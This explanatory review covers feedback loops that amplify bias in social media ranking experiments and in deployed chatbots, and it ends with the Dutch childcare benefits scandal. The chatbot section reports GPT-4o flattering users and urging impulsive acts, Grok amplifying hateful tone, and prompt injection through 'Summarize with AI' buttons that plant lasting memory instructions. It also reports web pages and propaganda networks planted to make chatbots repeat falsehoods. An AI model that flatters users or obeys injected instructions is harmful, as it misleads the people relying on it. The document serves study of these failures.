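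To keep a comparison group outside the loop, a lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on, and a hospital may have to withhold warnings that could help patients.

A vendor could answer part of the question more easily by running one fixed set of applicants through each successive model for the same job. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics do something similar with 939 past applicants and 495 of its models, which was possible because an old model always produces the same result from the same game data. If the gap between groups widened from version to version, the vendor could check how many of the employees used to train each new model had been recommended by the previous one.

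## Field studies of recommendation systems and social media feeds

Researchers have better experiments on social media feeds than on policing, hiring or lending, because a platform can show different versions of a feed to randomly chosen people. Feeds also adjust to each user's clicks, whereas a lender may use the same credit model for years. The experiments show that ranking changes what people see, sometimes favoring one political side. The evidence that ranking gradually leads people to more extreme content is weaker and conflicting, and most of the experiments were too short to detect a gradual change.

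### How a feed learns from its own choices

A recommendation system repeats three steps:

1. It predicts which items a user will respond to and shows those.
2. The user clicks on some of them, but has no chance to click on the items left out.
3. The system adds the clicks to its data and uses them to choose what to show next.

Pagan and colleagues classify this as a model loop. It can run alongside an individual loop, in which recommendations change what the user likes.

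The feedback loop could amplify several biases. Popularity bias favours items that are already popular more than their quality justifies. A political lean gives one side more space than it would get under some baseline, such as a chronological feed. Drift towards extreme content means that recommendations become more extreme as the user follows them.

Popularity bias can grow from a small early lead. Suppose two songs are equally good, and one in ten listeners clicks on whichever song the site shows. The site always shows the song with more clicks. If song A starts with six clicks and song B with five, then after 1,000 more listeners A has about 106 and B still has five. Two fake clicks on B at the start would have reversed the result. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that such a loop can also be useful, because it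 brings a good item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because it is good or because the system kept showing it.

### Twitter's comparison of ranked and chronological feeds

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users with the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a team that included Twitter staff, compared this control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of 4% of the other users. They tracked tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated for each party

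amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1.

A score of 0% means that ranking did not change the party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. In Canada the Liberals scored 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In Britain, Labour scored 112% and the Conservatives 176%. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

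When Huszár and colleagues measured amplification for each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between amplification and party. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. If ranking brings two politicians from the same party 100 extra readers each, the party gains 200 readers when these are different people but only 100 when they are the same.

Huszár and colleagues found that far-left and far-right parties in Germany, France and Spain generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties did, which gives little support to the fear that ranking favours extremes. The results for American news were less clear. Under one set of media ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly over the partisan left. Under another, the most partisan left-wing outlets gained least.

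These scores compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed, not with the clicks the ranking learned from. If users clicked more on conservative tweets, a system that copied their clicks exactly would still show a conservative lean. The experiment therefore shows that ranking shifted the feed's political balance, but not that the model exaggerated the bias in its training data.

### What ranking by engagement selects

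A later audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), examined the tone of posts. In February 2023, it collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged each tweet without seeing the two feeds separately.

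The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Users also said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, although ranking had made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's internal tests. A likely source of the bias is that models learn from clicks and viewing time, which record what catches people's attention. This can differ from what people say they want, so a model can learn accurately from its data and still serve its users badly.

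When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new order removed tweets from the user's opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For three months, some users got a chronological feed while others kept the ranked one. The table shows the approximate make-up of the Facebook feeds, based on results from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) and figures on like-minded and opposing sources from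 *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

| Content | Share of ranked feed | Share of chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From politically opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Ranking increased like-minded and uncivil content but reduced content from untrustworthy sources, so whether it made the feed "more biased" depends on which bias is meant. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

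A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced like-minded content by about a third for Facebook users. The experiment included 23,377 people, lasted three months, and had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, such as ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

An individual loop can build up only if the feed changes people. These results suggest that the feed has a weak effect over a few months, at least on political attitudes during a presidential campaign. Both experiments were collaborations with Meta, Facebook's owner. Iyer reports that the project's outside observer judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta's influence over the agenda had affected the researchers' independence.

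A more basic limitation is that both experiments reduced the influence of ranking on people who had already used ranked feeds for years. The project's leaders acknowledge that this history, or the experiments' short duration, might explain the lack of an effect.

### Switching the ranking on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that tested switching between ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

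Among those users, switching to the ranked feed moved several opinions in a conservative direction:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 points higher.
- A positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 points less common.

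The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first 100 posts in each version of the feed for several hundred participants who installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed, at 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes on average as chronological ones. This is consistent with popularity bias, but chronological posts are newer and have had less time to collect likes.

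The most important result for feedback loops is that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were more likely to follow a conservative account afterwards (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed). This also affected their chronological feeds, which depend only on whom they follow. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small group, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points.

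X recommended certain accounts, people followed them, and the follows continued to shape what they saw even without ranking. Of the field evidence here, this most clearly shows a system's output changing the data behind later feeds. It may also explain why switching the ranking off had so little effect on X and Facebook. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to ranking from people who accept the default, a possibility Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out.

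The experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop, so it does not show whether the ranking system responded to the new follows with an even more conservative feed, or whether the lean grew after seven weeks. It also took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, and another platform or owner might produce a different lean.

### Automated viewers on YouTube

Fears that recommendations drift towards extreme content have centred on YouTube, which usually plays its top recommendation automatically after each video. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, tested for this drift with more than 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser played 100 videos from one of five political categories, from left to right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the browser's YouTube homepage and followed a trail of "up next" recommendations.

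The recommendations matched the politics of the videos the browser had watched and became more extreme as it followed successive recommendations, especially for right-leaning browsers. Haroon and colleagues argue that earlier audits underestimated the problem because their browsers had no viewing history. In two such audits, 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels.

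An audit of this kind shows what YouTube offers to someone with a given history, but not what that person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared the two using real viewing histories from an American panel. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos that person had actually watched. The other three followed recommendations instead: one took the first "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

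Across 125 viewing histories, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the account that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It hardly changed over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a fast feedback loop. The recommender had no consistent effect on how popular the watched videos were.

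The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when a viewer's habits change. After an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The two studies partly conflict because they use different baselines. If a viewer would choose far-right videos half of the time and a recommender offers them 30% of the time, the recommendations are far more partisan than a centrist's but more moderate than the viewer's own choices. Haroon and colleagues' finding that recommendations became steadily more extreme is harder to reconcile with the other study. They used browsers that played videos from only one political category, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied the mixed viewing of real people. Real viewing histories are the better guide to ordinary use,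 though testing with a single category may reveal a risk to a small minority.

Neither result shows how YouTube's recommendations worked in earlier years. The company changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since then. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The people whose histories they copied had already been using YouTube, so the method would count any taste shaped by years of recommendations as the person's own preference.

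### Why simulated feeds narrow so easily

A simple simulation can turn a mild preference into a runaway loop. Suppose that 10% of the posts in a feed are political, that the user clicks on political posts twice as often as on others, and that each new feed copies the mix of the previous clicks. If the political share is x, the next share is

2x ÷ (1 + x).

The share rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%, and passes 99% after ten rounds. The user's tastes never change.

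If only half of each feed copies the clicks, and the other half comes from the user's own subscriptions and searches, where 10% of posts are political, the next share is x ÷ (1 + x) + 0.05. It settles at 25%. The loop still amplifies the preference, but political posts no longer fill the feed. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that real users often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A simulation that omits these routes will exaggerate how far recommendations narrow.

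Most tests of remedies are simulations or use fixed data. Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that tested methods of reducing bias while the system kept updating. Only 24 of 347 records qualified. Fourteen used simulations alone, seven used live tests alone and three used both. Only three of the ten studies with live tests measured fairness. The other seven measured performance, such as clicks, which cannot show whether a remedy reduced bias.

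Those 24 studies used more demanding tests than most of the literature. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods on fixed data, without updating the model. Such tests can miss later failures, and some simulations of many retraining rounds have found that a remedy can work at first and then fail. Companies have the means to run longer live tests, and 17 of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry.

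### What a platform experiment can miss

A randomised experiment can measure how ranking changes a feed today, but it can miss changes that ranking has already caused in everyone's feed. Suppose that ranking rewards angry posts, so people write more of them, and over several years they rise from 10% to 20% of all posts. Ranking then adds another five percentage points to the feeds of the people who use it. An experiment comparing the ranked feed (25%) with the chronological one (20%) would show an effect of five points, although the full effect, from the original 10% to 25%, is 15 points.

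In several of these studies, ranking also affected what the control group saw. Huszár and colleagues' control group saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds, which probably made the measured difference too small. Facebook users with a chronological feed likewise saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Milli and colleagues note that ranking can also influence whom people follow and what they write, and so gradually change the chronological feed used as the baseline.

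The other difficulty is that the published results cover short periods. Milli and colleagues compared the feeds at a single point, and the experiments on Facebook and X lasted three months or less. Twitter's control group had existed since 2016, long enough to show whether the political lean grew, but Huszár and colleagues published figures only for a few months of 2020. Even yearly figures would be hard to interpret, because Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve its ranking. A growing lean could therefore have come from redesigns instead of a feedback loop.

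A better test would assign whole communities with little contact between them to ranked or chronological feeds for several years. The platform would have to keep the ranking method fixed and train it separately in each community, so that clicks in one did not affect the feed in another. Researchers could then measure whether the communities diverged in what people posted and whom they followed, as well as in what they saw.

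## Case reports of chatbots changed by manipulation or by user feedback

Much of what the public knows about released chatbots becoming biased comes from case reports. These describe single events, usually after something went wrong, and lack the control groups of the social media experiments. But they show what happened in commercial products, often in the developer's own words. The cases differ in what the manipulation or feedback changed:

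| Route | What changes | What undoes it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model itself, for all users | Retraining, or restoring an older version | OpenAI's "goblins", possibly Tay |
| Ratings | The model itself, for all users | Retraining, or restoring an older version | GPT-4o |
| Memory | Notes that an assistant saves about one user | Deleting the notes | "Summarize with AI" buttons |
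| Retrieved pages | Web text that the chatbot looks up for an answer | Removing or outweighing the pages | Apollo-9, most of the Pravda evidence |
| System instructions | Text that the developer places before every conversation | Editing the text | Grok |

The effects of training data, ratings and memory can accumulate through learning, because they leave lasting changes that shape later answers. Web pages and system instructions normally affect answers only while they are in place. A falsehood on a web page can last longer if people republish a chatbot's answer that repeats it and a developer later trains on the copies, but none of these cases documents that whole sequence.

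### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded by changing the system instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

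The April update changed the model itself. OpenAI's post-training combines several reward signals that score the model's answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

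A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one three points ahead. If ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

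OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately, and a small number of users who tried the combined model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. Users' approval was both a reward in training and a reason to launch, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

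In this case, ratings helped bias a deployed model without any attacker. OpenAI withdrew the update before ratings of the flattering answers could train a successor, so the case does not show amplification over multiple rounds. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch.

### A habit that grew over several releases

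OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case closer to multi-round amplification, although the bias was only an overuse of certain words. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", for which it had trained the model with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

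During training, mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting as in answers with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The rewarded model wrote answers that mentioned goblins, some of its answers became fine-tuning examples, and models trained on those examples used the word more readily. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy setting.

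OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins when the model is used in Codex, its programming tool.

In this case, a bias grew across a company's successive models, which the retraining experiments could only imitate. But OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the loop and how much from the reward. OpenAI also designed the reward itself rather than taking it from users' ratings. If a reward happened to favour a political view or a group of people, that bias could presumably spread in the same way, and it might be harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

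### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the standard example of users corrupting a chatbot, but there is little evidence that it learned from them. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

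Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay had then added the phrases to its vocabulary. This was data poisoning if Tay stored the phrases and used them with other people, but if it only repeated them, users were manipulating the current input.

Two reports make it plausible that Tay learned from its users. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the chatbot's website said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later producing offensive posts of its own. But a chatbot can also produce a new offensive reply because of the message it is answering or the text it was trained on before launch. Microsoft would have had to publish Tay's logs or learning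 method to show whether Tay learned from users.

### Grok's instructions

Changes to system instructions explain much of what went wrong with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. According to an xAI statement included in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

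That person had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised stricter checks and a team to watch for problems around the clock, and it began publishing its system instructions. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February (The Decoder, 2025).

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed its own update, which restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new instructions.

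Willison (2025) reproduces the more detailed part of xAI's account. The company experimented with Grok's instructions and identified three lines as responsible. These were instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As a result, Grok reinforced whatever leaning users had introduced in a thread, including hate speech.

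This could create a feedback loop within a single thread, since a hateful reply from Grok becomes part of the input for its next one. The loop doesn't require the model to learn anything, and removing the instructions should end it.

Musk gave other explanations, saying on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. According to Maginative, he wrote three days later that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This suggests a problem with the training data rather than the instructions, which xAI's statement pointed to. Both may have contributed, since an instruction to match a hateful tone works only if the model has learned how to write that way.

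### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to make assistants favour their products. Microsoft (2026) describes a method that uses "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites:

1. A visitor clicks the button, which opens their AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
2. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source.
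3. If the assistant saves this instruction, it can affect recommendations in later conversations.

This starts as prompt injection, but its effect can outlast the conversation because the assistant saves the injected instruction as if it were the user's own preference. It doesn't change the underlying model or other people's assistants.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such prompts in links that passed through email. They came from 31 real companies in areas such as finance, health and legal services, and one company sold security products. Some prompts inserted whole passages of advertising. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

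Microsoft's findings show that companies are trying this, but not how often they succeed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft gave no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instructions. Some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Users can review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

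### Web pages written for chatbots

A company can influence many users at once by publishing pages for chatbots to find. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of tailoring pages to search engines. Much of it is legitimate, but it can also spread falsehoods.

Journalists at China's state broadcaster tested whether promotional articles could change what chatbots recommend. They invented a wristband, the Apollo-9, which supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors", and uploaded more than a dozen articles promoting it to a marketing platform. Two AI models began recommending it within hours, according to Cheng (2026), *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*. Three days later, several AI platforms were recommending it (China Media Project, 2026). The broadcaster revealed the test on 15 March 2026.

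Chinese regulators and experts called this "data poisoning", but the chatbots were probably repeating pages they had looked up. After the broadcast, they correctly described the Apollo-9 as a fake. The blog aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which had replaced the advertisements as the main source on the subject. The models had not become better at detecting such tricks, since a video creator fooled them with another invented product the day after the broadcast. Alibaba replied that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but the model could still repeat false recommendations from web pages.

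It is easy to manipulate what chatbots say about an invented product, because nobody else has written about it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, October 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about several topics, including a made-up concept, on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the made-up concept within a week, but posts on the other topics mostly had no effect.

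Some companies are paying to influence what chatbots say on subjects where plenty of other text exists. Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that Chinese listed companies hire specialists, for about 50,000 yuan a quarter, to shape what chatbots tell investors about the companies' earnings. The specialists promise that 80% to 90% of the investors who ask will see the company's preferred version, but Southern's report gives some reason to doubt this.

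Misleading recommendations also reach ordinary shoppers. In November, Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reported a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as copies of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Over half of those answers recommended the site. Smaller brands were affected most, which fits the idea that false pages do best where they have little competition. The test does not show whether the fraudsters were targeting chatbots, since they may have built the sites for search engines or for shoppers directly.

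### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots is by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. Researchers suspect that it published them mainly for AI systems to read, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 of these claims in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 rebutted it and 82 did neither.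 The AI Incident Database has a copy of the full report.

Daly reports in *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* that only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles. Of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no such link. Those answers may have drawn on the Pravda network indirectly, but other sources or the models' training could also explain them.

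A reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argues that chatbots cite these sites mainly where little else has been written. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots on 22 April 2025, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. The 34 all answered very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and only four of them supported a false claim.

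The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. But their own test was small and included only three questions about widely debunked claims, so the absence of Pravda links in those answers is weak evidence that good coverage prevents such links.

The two explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist can look for a subject that reputable media have ignored, or invent an event, and then supply the only articles about it. The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation online, tested this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by asking models about claims on pro-Kremlin sites that mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with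 a warning.

Two other audits in the second half of 2026 used broader sets of questions. The think tank Demos tested claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, as reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit, which used 6,000 questions generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

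| Audit | Number of answers | Answers that supported the claim or narrative |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The audits used different models and definitions, so the table does not show a trend. The Global Disinformation Index figure counts only answers that presented a claim as true. Greene and Shapiro's figure is for questions based on propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Their audit is the best guide to how leading chatbots handle the war in general, while the higher figures show what can happen on subjects that favour the propagandist.

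*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of other sources does not fully explain their use. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source had ties to a state.

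Blocking known sites may do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with false claims. When the Global Disinformation Index excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the results for only one answer out of 34, down from 30. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, perhaps because other sites carried the same claims.

Most of this evidence concerns pages that chatbots look up, and it does not show whether the network has changed what any model learned. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers have already removed the Pravda sites and other EU-sanctioned sources from its training data. The laboratory experiments with poisoned documents make this a sensible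 precaution, even if it is hard to plant an opinion about such a widely discussed war.

### How many cases go unnoticed

Case reports can't show how common these events are, because they leave out manipulation that nobody discovers, and companies may keep quiet about problems they fix before users complain. The audits of Russian propaganda do give rates, but for questions researchers chose rather than those people actually ask.

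The known cases were also unusually easy to notice. Praise for Hitler on a public network attracts attention within hours, while a slight preference for one bank or a slightly harsher tone towards one group might not. OpenAI included goblins in its first check only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked it to. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without a specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, so smaller shifts towards flattery could have gone undetected.

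Even counts of the known cases can be wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with a summary written by an AI system, reports that over 50 companies planted instructions, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

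## Could the effects be disastrous? Past harms, arguments and expert opinion

"Disastrous" could mean ruin for thousands of people, the failure of an institution, or lasting harm to a whole society or to humanity. The best-known chatbot failures did limited damage, and developers reversed most of them within days. In the Netherlands, a biased automated system played a part in a scandal that ruined thousands of families and brought down a government, though it is unclear whether a feedback loop made the bias worse. Nobody has observed lasting harm to a whole society from amplified bias, so the case that it could happen rests on arguments, simulations and expert judgement.

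### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for households on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and demands for repayment could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The AI Incident Database records a bill of over €100,000 sent to a student with three small children. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

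From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8, but they could not see why an application had scored so high.

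One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authorities said they had used it since 2013. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. The regulator judged this discriminatory and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data, including this indicator. Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

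It is less clear how far the model learned from its own selections. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, explains that officials put people they suspected on a watch list by hand. Staff then checked every application these people made, and the agency used the results to teach the model what correct and incorrect applications looked like. The letter does not say whether the agency also trained the model on the results of checking applications that the model had selected.

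The training examples could mislead the model even if staff followed the rules. Until October 2019, staff could reject an entire claim because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Some of the "incorrect" applications in the training data therefore probably came from parents who had made minor mistakes but were entitled to the money.

The agency dropped the nationality indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. This is some evidence against a runaway loop, which should have made the indicator more important. But other indicators may have taken over its role. A 2022 analysis found that "BSN age", which refers to the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect, presumably because immigrants receive their number later in life. The people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without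 Dutch nationality. None of these inquiries measured whether the gap between Dutch and foreign applicants grew as the model was retrained.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Most of the damage came from the law and the way officials applied it. The model only chose whom to check, and staff made every decision about the benefit. If parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, officials automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Poorer parents reached that threshold more easily because they had received larger benefits. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their anti-fraud work, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

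In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency studied what happened to the people the model selected. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Because staff applied the rules so strictly, that rate is weak evidence of how well the model found real errors.

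The applications came from more than 80,000 people, of whom the compensation agency has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair. That is less than a third of even the 19,000 parents who had received compensation by mid-2021. Many of the other parents came under suspicion in investigations of childcare providers. Investigators did not use the model to choose those cases, although they sometimes looked up parents' risk scores.

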